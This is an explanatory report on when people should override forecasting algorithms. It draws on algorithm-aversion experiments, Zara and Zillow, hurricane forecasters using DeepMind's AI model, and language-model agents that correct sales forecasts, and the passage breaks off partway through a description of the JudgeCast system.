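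*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, with 2,367 participants, on why people often prefer a human forecaster to a more accurate algorithm. In the first, participants used application data to predict each business student's performance as a class percentile, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. Some participants first saw the model's results for 15 students, some made their own 15 predictions and saw how those turned out, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next ten predictions or their own would determine a cash bonus. In other experiments, participants chose between the model and another person, or ranked American states by number of airline passengers.

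The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's average errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students, and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what participants saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. The 741 participants who saw the model and a person side by side were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

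Some of the lost confidence was justified. Participants who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, while those who had seen its results expected 15. It ranked only 6 exactly right. But participants who had seen the model's errors were wrong to rate it about equal to the human forecaster and then mostly bet on the human.

Giving up on a model after large errors makes sense if a structural break caused them. These experiments had no break, and participants reacted to the model's ordinary errors. The sandwich shop's formula typically misses by about 20 sandwiches, so a manager who expects it to be nearly perfect will see signs of failure most weeks. The participants were students and online workers who had no information that the model lacked, so the results don't show how an experienced planner with outside information would choose.

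The label on the software also affects how much people intervene. McKinley and colleagues ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People made larger corrections after poor performance by a system labelled "AI" than after equally poor performance by a traditional one. The researchers think this is because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. But users made smaller corrections as the system improved, so their distrust did respond to evidence.

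### Finding reasons to change a good forecast

People also change forecasts they have no particular reason to distrust. Optimism is one cause, as the British manufacturers' upward corrections suggested. Another is that random movements are easy to explain after the fact. If a product's weekly sales vary purely by chance, there is a 1-in-12 chance that they will rise or fall steadily over any four weeks. A manager with a dozen products will see about one such run every week, and in a chain with 3,000 products there will be about 250. A manager who notices a run of rising sales can usually find something to explain it, such as warm weather or a new office nearby. The explanation feels like a broken-leg cue. She can test it by asking whether she would have predicted the rise from the warm weather before seeing the sales.

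Colleagues also put pressure on planners to intervene. A sales director may want a forecast that matches the target, and changing the number is easier than arguing. Planners may also make changes to show that they are working, because checking 100 forecasts and leaving them all alone produces no visible result, even if it was excellent work. A company encourages this when it judges planners by how many forecasts they change. It would do better to judge them by forecast value added and to give them credit for justified decisions to leave a forecast alone.

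### Price recommendations at Zara

Overseers sometimes make needless overrides even when their incentives are good. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara, where one manager per country set the discounts each week. From 2010, most of these managers received price recommendations from software that forecast demand and chose the prices expected to bring in the most revenue. A pilot in two countries had raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Because the managers' pay rose with revenue, the company expected them to follow the recommendations, but in the winter 2010 sale they often didn't.

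| Decision | Countries with Zara's own stores | Franchise countries |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | 61.0% | 46.4% |
| Set a lower price | 22.6% | 38.5% |
| Set a higher price | 16.4% | 15.1% |

The overrides resembled how managers had set prices before the software arrived. They used to cut a price if, at the current pace of sales, some stock would be left at the end of the season. They also merged price categories to have fewer decisions to make. The software sometimes recommended leaving stock unsold because a deeper discount would have brought in less revenue overall. In countries with Zara's own stores, each extra week the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by 0.9 percentage points, and each extra price category in a product group raised it by 2.6 points.

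The own-store managers overrode the software more when they had more prices to set, even though one might expect them to welcome its help then. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca speculate that these managers, who all worked at headquarters, may have felt they had to prove themselves to their peers. However, they still followed the software more often overall than the franchise managers, who worked separately. The study helps explain why managers departed from the recommendations, but it doesn't estimate how much each override gained or lost.

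A planner who used to raise every spreadsheet forecast by 10% to avoid running out of stock may keep doing so after moving to an automated system, even if that system already includes a safety margin.

### Approving forecasts without checking them

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm, or follow a wrong output despite having evidence against it. The shop manager makes the first mistake if she doesn't look at the forecasts on Monday because the software hasn't flagged any. She makes the second if she has read the council's notice but still accepts the forecast of 200 because she assumes the software allowed for the closure.

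Such mistakes are hard to notice because approving everything usually works. Suppose 2% of forecasts contain a serious error. A reviewer who approves them all unread will be right 98% of the time, while a careful reviewer who catches half of the errors and never changes a good forecast will be right 99%. A company that looks only at this percentage can hardly tell the two apart. It could instead mix in a few forecasts that it knows to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. It would have to remove these forecasts before anyone used them to order stock.

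Loss of practice is a slower problem. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators skilled, but still leaves them to take over in unusual situations, which demand more skill. A shop manager who has forecast sales by hand for years may know how many customers walk over from the offices across the road. Her successor, who has only approved the software's numbers, has had less reason to learn this and will find it harder to estimate how much sales will fall if the offices close.

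Someone who has only watched a system may also not know what it already takes into account, which makes them more likely to adjust a forecast for an event it already includes. Pilots and control-room staff may have to take over within seconds, but a forecaster usually has hours or days, so slow reactions do less harm than lost knowledge of the business.

There is much less evidence that forecasters intervene too little than that they intervene too much. At Zara, each extra price category made franchise managers 1.5 percentage points less likely to override the software, perhaps because they left the harder work to it. The result was only weakly significant, and if the software's prices were better on average, managers were right to leave the work to it. The evidence from the British manufacturers is clearer, because the forecasts that their planners did not adjust had a higher average percentage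 error than copying the previous month's sales.

A model's forecast can also influence people who are free to ignore it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) asked people to predict pupils' percentiles on a mathematics test. People who could see the model's forecasts while making their own differed from the model by 8 percentiles on average, compared with 19 for people who couldn't. Seeing the forecasts made people more accurate because the model was good. After a structural break, the same pull towards the model's forecast would keep people's corrections too small.

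### Zillow's home-buying programme

The property website Zillow is a popular example of a company whose algorithm failed because conditions changed. Its Zillow Offers service bought homes from their owners, renovated them and resold them. In November 2021, the company announced that it would close the service, and Zillow Group (2021) gave "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices" as the main reason. The company wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter because it had bought them for more than it now expected to sell them for. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses for the fourth quarter.

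Zillow did have trouble forecasting home prices. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said on a 2021 earnings call that the business depended on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. The company aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on its homes, but it made 5.8% in the second quarter and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had been wrong in both directions because the pandemic first froze the housing market and then pushed prices up at an unprecedented rate. Fortune (2022) also reported that by the spring of 2021 the algorithm was struggling to predict prices.

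But people decided how to use these forecasts. Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter, more than double its first-quarter number, and 9,680 in the third. It sold only 3,032 that quarter, according to Michigan Public (2021). The $304 million write-down works out at about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. If Zillow had kept to its second-quarter pace and lost the same amount on each home, the write-down would have been about $119 million. On this rough calculation, the faster buying accounts for about $185 million of the write-down.

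People may also have raised the prices. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, 2021) examined the programme's failure in the *Wall Street Journal*. Passages from the newspaper quoted by Views by the Bay (2021) describe a plan called Project Ketchup, meant to help Zillow catch up with its competitor Opendoor. People familiar with the plan said it involved offering well above the value set by the algorithm and the company's analysts. Investors suing Zillow allege that purchasing managers increased the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, according to the court order in *Jaeger v Zillow Group Inc* (2024). A court has not yet tested this claim, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* gives September 2027 as the trial date.

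Zillow's sales revenue for the third quarter was about $387,000 per home, and 7% of that is $27,000, close to the average write-down of $31,000. If managers added the maximum of 7% to most offers, those increases could explain most of the loss on each home. The public evidence doesn't show how many offers they raised or by how much on average. Raising offers might have been reasonable at first. The large profit in the second quarter suggests that homes were selling for more than forecast, and adding the latest error to the next forecast is a standard correction. However, this correction makes the forecast too high once the boom slows.

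Zillow's managers also overestimated how quickly the company could expand its operations, as chief financial officer Allen Parker admitted on the earnings call, and renovation workers were in short supply. The resulting backlog meant that Zillow held homes for longer. It effectively had to forecast prices further ahead, and the market had more time to move after each purchase.

Nobody outside Zillow can divide the loss exactly between bad forecasts and bad decisions, but people were involved throughout. Pricing analysts had worked alongside the algorithm from the start, and managers chose to buy two and a half times as many homes in a quarter when its forecasts were already unreliable. Closing the service was also a human intervention. Barton said the company could have blamed rare events, adjusted its models and carried on, but that it would be naive to expect no more such shocks.

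### Limiting the size of corrections

In experiments published in 2016, Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could slightly change its forecasts. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using only their own forecasts and using the model's, and they differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts. The table shows how many chose the model.

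| Right to change the model's forecasts | Laboratory experiment | Online experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | – | 68% |
| Each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | – | 71% |
| Each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Any amount, but only 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% | – |

Even a nearly worthless right to make changes persuaded many people to use the model, which made their forecasts more accurate, although the changes themselves didn't help. In a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers assigned the method for the first round at random. People who could change the model's forecasts freely did significantly worse than those who had to accept them, while those who could change them by at most 10 percentiles did about as well as the model alone. In the second round, participants chose their own method, and the average errors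 were 17.9 percentiles with the limit, 18.2 for the model alone, 20.3 with free changes and 24.5 for people's own forecasts.

A limit is therefore a good way to get reluctant people to use a sound model, but it is much less suitable when conditions change. Suppose the sandwich shop allows corrections of up to 20 sandwiches. In the week of the road closure, the manager can lower the forecast only from 200 to 180, which is still 80 above actual sales of 100. Her own forecast of 120 would have missed by only 20, so the limit adds 60 to the error. If the limit prevents one sandwich of error in each of 50 ordinary weeks, it prevents 50 in total, which is less than it adds in that single week. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that tight limits may not help when forecasters have important information that the model lacks. A company could set a low limit for routine changes and allow larger ones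 for a documented event.

### Showing people how accurate the forecasts are

If people lose confidence in a system because they expect too much of it, telling them how accurate it is might help. *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information* (Cillo, Sessa and colleagues, 2026) compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate but didn't use their advice more. When the researchers stated the accuracy, participants used advice from every kind of source more, and relied most on the more accurate ones.

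This seems to conflict with the laboratory experiment in which only 32% of people chose a model whose average error they knew. But participants had to use either the model's forecasts or their own, and they weren't told how large their own errors were likely to be. An average error of 17.5 percentiles may sound bad to someone who doesn't know that people's average error is about 25. A planner should therefore see the model's past error next to the error of the corrected forecasts.

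Zara's attempts to change its managers' behaviour also suggest that a performance figure needs a comparison to be effective. In 2011 the company began showing managers their revenue relative to the original value of their stock, but this had no significant effect on how often they followed the software. In 2012 it added each manager's figure for the same week of the previous year. The rate at which franchise managers followed the software then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate for managers of Zara's own stores.

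The company made each change everywhere at once, so this wasn't a randomised experiment. Adherence rose by 15 points among the franchise managers who had followed the software least and fell by 5 among those who had followed it most. Some of that pattern could be chance, because unusually low or high figures tend to be closer to the average in the next period. The comparison with last year would also mislead managers after a structural break. If demand had halved, everyone's revenue would look poor, whether or not they had followed good advice.

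### Asking for reasons and rehearsing past breaks

There is less direct evidence for requiring people to give reasons for their corrections. The European grocer's results suggest that a reason can help separate good corrections from bad ones, since planners there did better when they had information that the system lacked. But people who find explanations for random movements in sales can easily enter them on a form, so the form should accept only facts that a colleague can check.

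The case for practising on past breaks rests mostly on an analogy with pilots, who rehearse engine failures in simulators because they rarely meet them in the air. A planner could work through an old week with only the sales, forecasts and news available at the time, decide whether to change the forecast, and then see the outcome. The product's name and the dates should be hidden so that planners don't recognise periods they remember, such as the spring of 2020. The exercise should also include ordinary weeks, in which the right decision is to leave the forecast alone. Otherwise, training meant to reduce automation bias may teach planners to expect breaks too often and make more needless corrections.

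### What EU law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, override or ignore it, and stop the system. The article also says they should be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but it does not mention the opposite tendency to override a good system.

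Most of the forecasts discussed so far, such as those of sandwich sales or house prices, fall outside this rule. The uses it lists include certain predictions about individual people, such as whether they will repay a loan or commit another crime, which Burgess tried to predict for parolees in the 1920s. They also include AI used as a safety component in running road traffic or supplying electricity, gas or water, which could cover some demand forecasts. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties. The Digital Omnibus, an amending package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones them to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

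## Hurricane forecasting: experts working with AI weather models

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) in Miami makes few enough forecasts to give each one close attention, which a large retailer cannot do for all of its forecasts. In 2025 the center issued 538 forecasts for storms in the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, whereas the retailer in the earlier example makes 26,000 every week. A specialist writes each hurricane center forecast and publishes the reasons with it, and the center scores every forecast after the season. In 2025 the specialists also began using AI models in live forecasting, and one of the models soon predicted where storms would go more accurately than they did.

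### Three hours to write a forecast

The center issues a new forecast for each active storm every six hours. It gives the storm's position and top wind speed at eight times, from 12 hours to five days ahead. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical cycle, which starts at noon Greenwich time and ends with publication at three. The specialist uses satellites, radar and sometimes aircraft that fly into the storm to determine its location and strength, and compares the models' forecasts.

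Global models, such as the American GFS and the European centre's model, simulate the whole atmosphere with the equations of physics. They are often good at predicting a storm's track but too coarse to predict its intensity (the strength of its winds). Regional hurricane models simulate a smaller area in finer detail. AI models start from the current weather and apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. The specialist also has blends of several models. The simplest are averages, while one called HCCA weights the models by past performance and corrects their usual biases, much as the combination formula described earlier does.

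Some models finish too late to use directly. The noon run of the GFS isn't ready until about four, an hour after the deadline, so the center uses the run from six hours earlier. Before the specialist compares the models, software shifts that earlier run to match the storm's observed position at noon. If the run put the storm 30 miles too far west, the software moves its track east. This is the same correction as adding a model's latest error to its next forecast.

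### The Category 5 forecast for Hurricane Melissa

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a tropical storm south of Jamaica with winds of 70 miles an hour. About 40 of the 50 forecasts in the ensemble from Google DeepMind's AI model had Melissa reaching Category 5, which starts at 157 miles an hour. Earlier runs had given similar numbers. But Philippe Papin, the specialist on duty at the National Hurricane Center, wrote in *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet" because the track was uncertain. The official forecast peaked at 155 miles an hour, at the top of Category 4.

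Six hours later, in the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025), Papin raised the forecast peak to 160 miles an hour. Melissa was then a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 90 miles an hour, and the center had never forecast a Category 5 from such a weak starting point. The share of DeepMind's forecasts that reached Category 5 was still four-fifths, so the AI model provided no new reason to raise the forecast, but the other evidence had changed. An eye was forming, and a satellite image showed a ring that often precedes rapid strengthening. A regional model now also predicted Category 5, and the GFS, which had put the storm too far east from the start, now predicted landfall in Jamaica.

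The change from Category 4 to Category 5 was only five miles an hour, and the discussion stressed that it made very little practical difference. Papin had made a bolder forecast two days earlier in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025), predicting that Melissa, then a lopsided storm with winds of 45 miles an hour, would reach 145. All 50 of DeepMind's forecasts showed it becoming a major hurricane (Category 3 or above), but some regional models predicted an even stronger storm than the official forecast did. The AI model was therefore an important reason for the early warning, but not the only one.

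*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) credits the National Hurricane Center with almost three days' notice of Hurricane Melissa's Category 5 landfall. That is slightly generous, because on 25 October the center forecast that Melissa would peak south of Jamaica and that its winds would weaken to 150 miles an hour or less before it came ashore. It landed with winds of about 185 miles an hour. Even so, the official forecasts of Melissa's intensity up to four days ahead had smaller errors than those of every model, including DeepMind's, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*.

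DeepMind's model gave the earlier signal. Google DeepMind's *AI breakthrough* (2026) puts the model's confidence in a Category 5 landfall at 80% five days ahead and near 100% three days ahead. The three-day figure is hard to reconcile with Papin's discussions, in which Papin still counted about four-fifths of the ensemble as supporting the forecast three days before landfall.

### The final scores for 2025

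Before the season ended, Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami calculated that DeepMind's average track error five days ahead was 165 nautical miles, against 360 for the GFS. (A nautical mile is about 1.15 ordinary miles.) Jacobs (2025), in *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*, reported that DeepMind had also beaten the official human forecasts. The center's final figures, in nautical miles, are less one-sided:

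| Forecast | Atlantic, 3 days | Atlantic, 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 3 days | Eastern Pacific, 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 67 | 173 | 45 | 87 |
| Official | 81 | 169 | 53 | 112 |
| HCCA blend | 87 | 162 | 57 | 121 |
| European model | 103 | 175 | 71 | 136 |
| GFS | 129 | 362 | 78 | 159 |

DeepMind still had a large lead over the GFS, but the GFS had an exceptionally bad year in the Atlantic. The European physics-based model was almost as accurate as DeepMind there at five days. DeepMind also beat the official Atlantic forecasts at every horizon up to four days, by 18% at three days, but not at five days. The five-day figures come from only 59 forecasts of at most 11 storms, so a gap of a few miles is weak evidence that one forecast is better than another.

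The official forecasts did better on intensity. In the eastern Pacific they beat DeepMind at every horizon. In the Atlantic the two were close, except that 12 hours ahead the official error was 6.1 knots and DeepMind's was 7.1. (A knot is one nautical mile an hour.)

On these figures, the official track forecasts in 2025 were not more skilful than every individual model, although Hogsett says in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* that the official forecast is more skilful than any individual model.

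### Following the AI model on Isaias

The center added DeepMind's model to some of its blends in 2026. In August, *Nature* published *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, the paper on DeepMind's cyclone model. Its abstract, reproduced in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts*, reports an average lead-time gain of a day or more over leading operational models on storms from 2023 to 2025. This means its three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the other models' two-day forecasts.

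Google lists several people from the center among the paper's authors, including Hogsett and two who helped write the verification report. It also lists James Franklin, a retired branch chief whose running scores are the source for much of the press coverage. These scores are averages of distances, which leaves little room for bias, but the model's main evaluators are connected to the project.

In 2026, the specialists faced a harder decision about whether to trust DeepMind's model. When the center issued its first forecast for the storm that became Hurricane Isaias, on 6 October, the physics-based models disagreed, but most predicted a weaker storm heading for Louisiana or Mississippi. DeepMind's model predicted it would head for the Florida Panhandle. KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias* reports that the specialists stayed close to that prediction and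 forecast a Category 2 hurricane from the first advisory.

Hurricane Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on Friday night as a Category 2 storm, after briefly reaching Category 3. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) cites an analysis by the firm HurriLab, which found that the physics-based models predicted landfall more than a day late and that their track errors were over twice the recent average. Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours.

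An equal average of the two groups of models would have put the landfall somewhere around the Alabama coast, where neither group had forecast it. The specialists had to choose, and NHC director Michael Brennan gave several reasons for their choice. The physics-based forecasts kept changing, while the AI forecasts were steadier from run to run and had a good record. The center also knew the model's training data, because it had helped Google train the model on the center's own reconstructions of past storms.

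The specialists' main risk with Isaias was staying too long with the older models, the reverse of the sandwich shop's problem. The model trained on past weather predicted the storm's track better than the physics-based models did, even though conditions were unusual. Isaias formed during an extreme El Niño and was the latest first hurricane of any Atlantic season on record.

According to Infobae, however, Brennan said the specialists' official intensity forecasts for Isaias were 20% to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's. DeepMind's model had also done badly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific. Melissa and Isaias became well known partly because the AI model was right, so they can't show how often it is right to trust the model early. In Freedman (2025), *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, Hogsett similarly prefers results over a whole season to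 those for one storm.

Results for the 2026 season up to early September suggest that the specialists could have followed DeepMind's track forecasts more closely. Its five-day track forecasts were as much as 30% more accurate than the official ones, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the HCCA blend was better than both. These figures are preliminary, and preliminary figures in 2025 overstated DeepMind's lead.

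### Models that jump and forecasters who don't

In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, who runs the center's operations division, warns that single models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. DeepMind's model did this on 23 October 2025, when its average track for Melissa moved abruptly from the northeastern side of the model tracks to the southwestern side. Papin moved the official track only slightly south.

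Forecasters call this continuity. It involves the same trade-off as exponential smoothing, except that a person decides how quickly the forecast moves. If the models' landfall point makes a real shift of 100 miles and the specialist closes half of the remaining gap at each update, the official forecast is still about 12 miles short after three updates.

Steadier forecasts make evacuations easier to plan, and Local 10 reports that the center knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, shows why a single score isn't enough to judge whether that tradeoff is worthwhile. DeepMind had by far the lowest average track error, but its forecasts shifted a lot from one to the next. Franklin judged that the official forecast settled on the right track sooner.

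Continuity can also make experts slow to accept a change. The center used to raise its intensity forecasts in steps as a storm strengthened, so they often lagged behind its actual strength. According to KSL, that habit seems to have ended, and AI is only part of the reason. Brennan also mentions bold early forecasts for Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, before the center used DeepMind's model.

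### Trusting a forecast without knowing the reason for it

In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, the meteorologist Michael Lowry says of AI models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and adds that the same is true of their mistakes. McNoldy is also uncomfortable with this. The model divides the world into squares 28 kilometres across, which should be too coarse to capture the core of a hurricane, and even its developers can only partly explain its success.

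DeepMind's model predicts the surrounding weather as well as the storm, so a specialist can partly check a forecast by judging whether the high-pressure ridge steering the storm is plausible. Including cyclones in the training data also helps explain why some AI models predict intensity better than others. The European centre's AI model was excellent at predicting storm tracks in 2025 but predicted intensity less accurately than a simple projection from past storms. DeepMind also trained its model on records of nearly 5,000 past cyclones, according to ETV Bharat's *How Google DeepMind's Open-Source WeatherNext AI Gives Forecasters An Extra Day* (2026).

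Specialists lack a reason to believe or doubt any particular forecast, so they have to rely on the model's past accuracy. That works well for familiar kinds of storm, but it is a much less reliable guide to a storm unlike any in the training data. The experiment that withheld strong cyclones from training showed this, because those models had scored normally on everything else. Melissa doesn't remove this worry, because although it tied the record for the strongest Atlantic landfall, the model's training data covered thousands of cyclones, including others of similar strength.

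Keeping the physics-based models is therefore sensible even in years when AI models outperform them. Hogsett points out that the two make different kinds of error, so a disagreement between them can alert a specialist to a doubtful forecast. They disagreed on Isaias, though in that case the AI model was right.

### What the specialist adds to accuracy

For Atlantic tracks three days ahead in 2025, forecast value added was negative or positive depending on the baseline: the official forecast's error was 15 nautical miles larger than DeepMind's and 6 smaller than the HCCA blend's. The specialists' modest advantage over the blend may have come from giving weight to DeepMind's model, which they could consult but which didn't enter the center's blends until 2026.

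That was still useful because people can start using a promising new model before there is enough data to set its weight by formula. The benefit should shrink once the formula includes the model. Over 2023–25 as a whole, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as skilful as the best blends. Experts and formulas often tied in Meehl's field too.

The evidence for human skill is stronger on intensity, especially in the first hours. The official Atlantic intensity forecasts beat all the models and blends in the center's comparison at 12 hours ahead. Brown says this is because an algorithm doesn't use live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure. In the eastern Pacific, where aircraft visit far fewer storms, the HCCA blend was slightly better than the specialists at 12 hours ahead. That fits Brown's explanation but doesn't prove it.

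Specialists also did well at predicting rapid intensification, a rise of at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The center measures this with the critical success index:

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster who catches 6 of 10 rapid intensifications and raises 3 false alarms scores 6 / (6 + 4 + 3), or 0.46. The official forecasts scored higher than every model in 2025, including DeepMind's. But the center calculated the score only for storms that intensified rapidly at some point. This left out false alarms about storms that never did, which favours forecasters who predict rapid intensification often. A separate comparison for 2023–25 also counted cases in which someone forecast rapid intensification and it didn't happen. The official Atlantic forecasts still had smaller errors than the models at almost every horizon, though most of those cases came before DeepMind's model was in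 use.

People can also improve forecasts in ways these comparisons don't measure. In September 2025 the models disagreed about Imelda, partly because Hurricane Humberto was close by. For the first time, the center had aircraft circle both storms on the same flight to collect more data for the models. Better data can improve both the models' forecasts and the official one, so comparing them would not show what the people who planned the flights contributed.

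To find out what the specialists add, the center would need a fair automated forecast to compare with theirs. Its usual baseline, a formula based on past storms and the current storm's motion, indicates how hard a season was to forecast but is far too weak for this comparison. Cangialosi and colleagues note that others have recommended a blend of models instead. The blend should include DeepMind's model, follow rules fixed before the season starts, and use only information available by the specialist's deadline. A second version could average each model's last few runs to test whether keeping forecasts consistent from one to the next requires a person.

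A comparison of specialists and software should count storms as well as forecasts, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share errors. If the two were equally good, the specialists would still do better on at least 8 of 11 storms about 11% of the time, and on at least 9 about 3% of the time. One season will therefore rarely show which is better.

Researchers already have much of the data they need. The National Hurricane Center publishes the errors of individual official forecasts going back to 1970, and its forecast discussions give the specialists' reasons, which the companies in Fildes and Goodwin's study did not record effectively. Researchers could pick out the forecasts in which a specialist departed from the blend, sort them by reason, such as new aircraft data or doubts about one model, and see which kinds of departure helped. In a direct experiment, a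 second specialist would write unpublished forecasts without seeing the AI models. Comparing these with the official forecasts would show how much the AI models help the specialists, and comparing the official forecasts with the automatic blend would show how much the specialists improve on it.

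## Language models that make the corrections

Much of the information a planner adds to a forecast is public. Holiday dates are in the calendar, strikes are in the news, and the council that closes the sandwich shop's road probably posts a notice on its website. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can read all of this. If it can also use it to adjust the forecast sensibly, it can take over part of the planner's job. It could also check all of a large retailer's weekly forecasts, which planners don't have time to do.

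### Trip.com's forecast editor

Researchers at the travel company Trip.com have built a system that works this way. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and tests it on ticket sales. Google's pretrained model TimesFM first produces a baseline forecast from past sales alone. An agent, meaning a language model that can run software tools, then works on a table with four columns: the date, actual sales, the baseline forecast and the final forecast. The agent can change only the final forecast, which starts as a copy of the baseline.

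Even there, it can't simply write in a new series of numbers. The software accepts four kinds of edit:

- copying the baseline into the final column
- multiplying, adding to or capping the forecast over a range of dates
- replacing the forecast on particular dates
- applying a list of such edits that the agent has prepared beforehand

Before making an edit, the agent can look up holidays, past sales for the same period and notes on its own earlier errors. It has to give evidence and a confidence level for each edit, and the system logs both. The software rejects any edit that would alter past sales or the baseline. The agent's instructions are to leave the forecast alone if the baseline already includes the event. Most of this matches the procedure for human corrections described earlier. However, a planner in a hurry can leave the reason blank, and can also overwrite the baseline, which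 the agent can't do.

### One air route over Spring Festival

The researchers tested the system on daily sales for one popular domestic air route in China, from January 2024 to May 2026. They rescaled the figures to hide the true volumes, so the errors are in arbitrary units. Spring Festival, the Chinese New Year holiday, falls on different dates each year, and sales on this route drop sharply while it lasts. In 2026 the holiday ran from 15 to 23 February, and the forecasts started on 1 February.

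TimesFM, which had no calendar, predicted 842 to 1,449 sales a day during the holiday. The agent found that the matching holiday in 2025 began on 28 January and that daily sales then ranged from 347 to 523. It replaced the baseline with the 2025 figures, day by day, and lowered the forecast for the six days before the holiday. The table includes Prophet, a standard statistical model that the researchers supplied with holiday dates.

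| Forecast | MAE, holiday | MAPE, holiday | MAE, all 23 days | MAPE, all 23 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 857 | 263% | 530 | 131% |
| Prophet with holidays | 507 | 156% | 342 | 83% |
| TimesFM revised by the agent | 102 | 33% | 119 | 22% |

This is a large improvement, but the agent's holiday forecast was essentially last year's sales moved to the right dates, which a few lines of code could have produced. Liao and colleagues didn't compare the agent with such a rule. The agent's contribution was detecting that the baseline had missed the holiday, finding the matching dates and choosing a suitable edit. That would be much more useful to a company with thousands of series and many kinds of event than it is for one annual holiday on one route.

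A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays. The agent's MAE was 186, slightly worse than Prophet's 183, although its MAPE was much better, at 19% against 27%. The published averages for each holiday make it possible to work out the errors on the remaining days:

| Forecast | MAE, all 126 days | MAE, 20 holiday days | MAE, 106 other days |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 260 | 558 | 204 |
| Prophet with holidays | 183 | 342 | 153 |
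| TimesFM revised by the agent | 186 | 85 | 205 |

The agent changed only the holiday forecasts, so on ordinary days it kept TimesFM's errors, which were a third larger than Prophet's. This doesn't show in MAPE, which gives extra weight to holidays because sales are low then. Using Prophet's forecasts on ordinary days and the agent's on holidays would have cut the MAE to about 142. A company that buys an agent to correct its forecasts still needs to choose a good baseline model.

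The researchers also tested whether the agent could learn from its errors over three ordinary weeks in January 2026. After each week, the agent recorded how far sales had differed from the baseline. Using these records raised the MAE slightly in the second week, from 172 to 176, but cut it from 93 to 60 in the third. By then the records showed that sales had been 2.5% above the baseline in the first week and 18% above it in the second, so the agent had good reason to raise its forecast. Using the records this way is much like shifting a forecast by its recent error, and it has the same weakness. Two weeks of results are too few to show whether the memory helps on average.

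A single route is enough to show that an agent can find a relevant fact, match it to past data and make a traceable correction, but not how often it would get this wrong. The dates of all four holidays were known long in advance, and the previous year's sales were a good guide to each. A typhoon or a new competitor would have been a harder test. The study also didn't include a human planner, who would certainly have known about Spring Festival.

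### JudgeCast

When one event dominates, a planner can use last year's sales to estimate the size of a correction. This is harder when several things happen at once. If demand beats the forecast on a rainy day with a promotion, the promotion may have been stronger than expected, the rain may have mattered less, or the rain may have changed how customers responded to the promotion. The size of the error doesn't show which explanation is right, so a planner who looks only at the error may draw the wrong conclusion.

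Kwon, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *JudgeCast*, propose a system that separates judging an event's effect from choosing the size of the correction:

1. The pretrained model Chronos-2 makes a baseline forecast from past values alone.
2. A language model, GPT-5 mini, labels the expected effect of each outside influence at each point in the forecast. The five labels run from a strong decrease to a strong increase.
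3. The language model turns each combination of labels into a number and adds it to the baseline.
4. When the actual values arrive, it proposes four other sets of labels that might explain the baseline's error, and works out the correction that each set would have produced.
5. The system stores the set whose correction came closest to that error, provided it beats making no correction. The language model then consults similar stored cases when it makes later forecasts.

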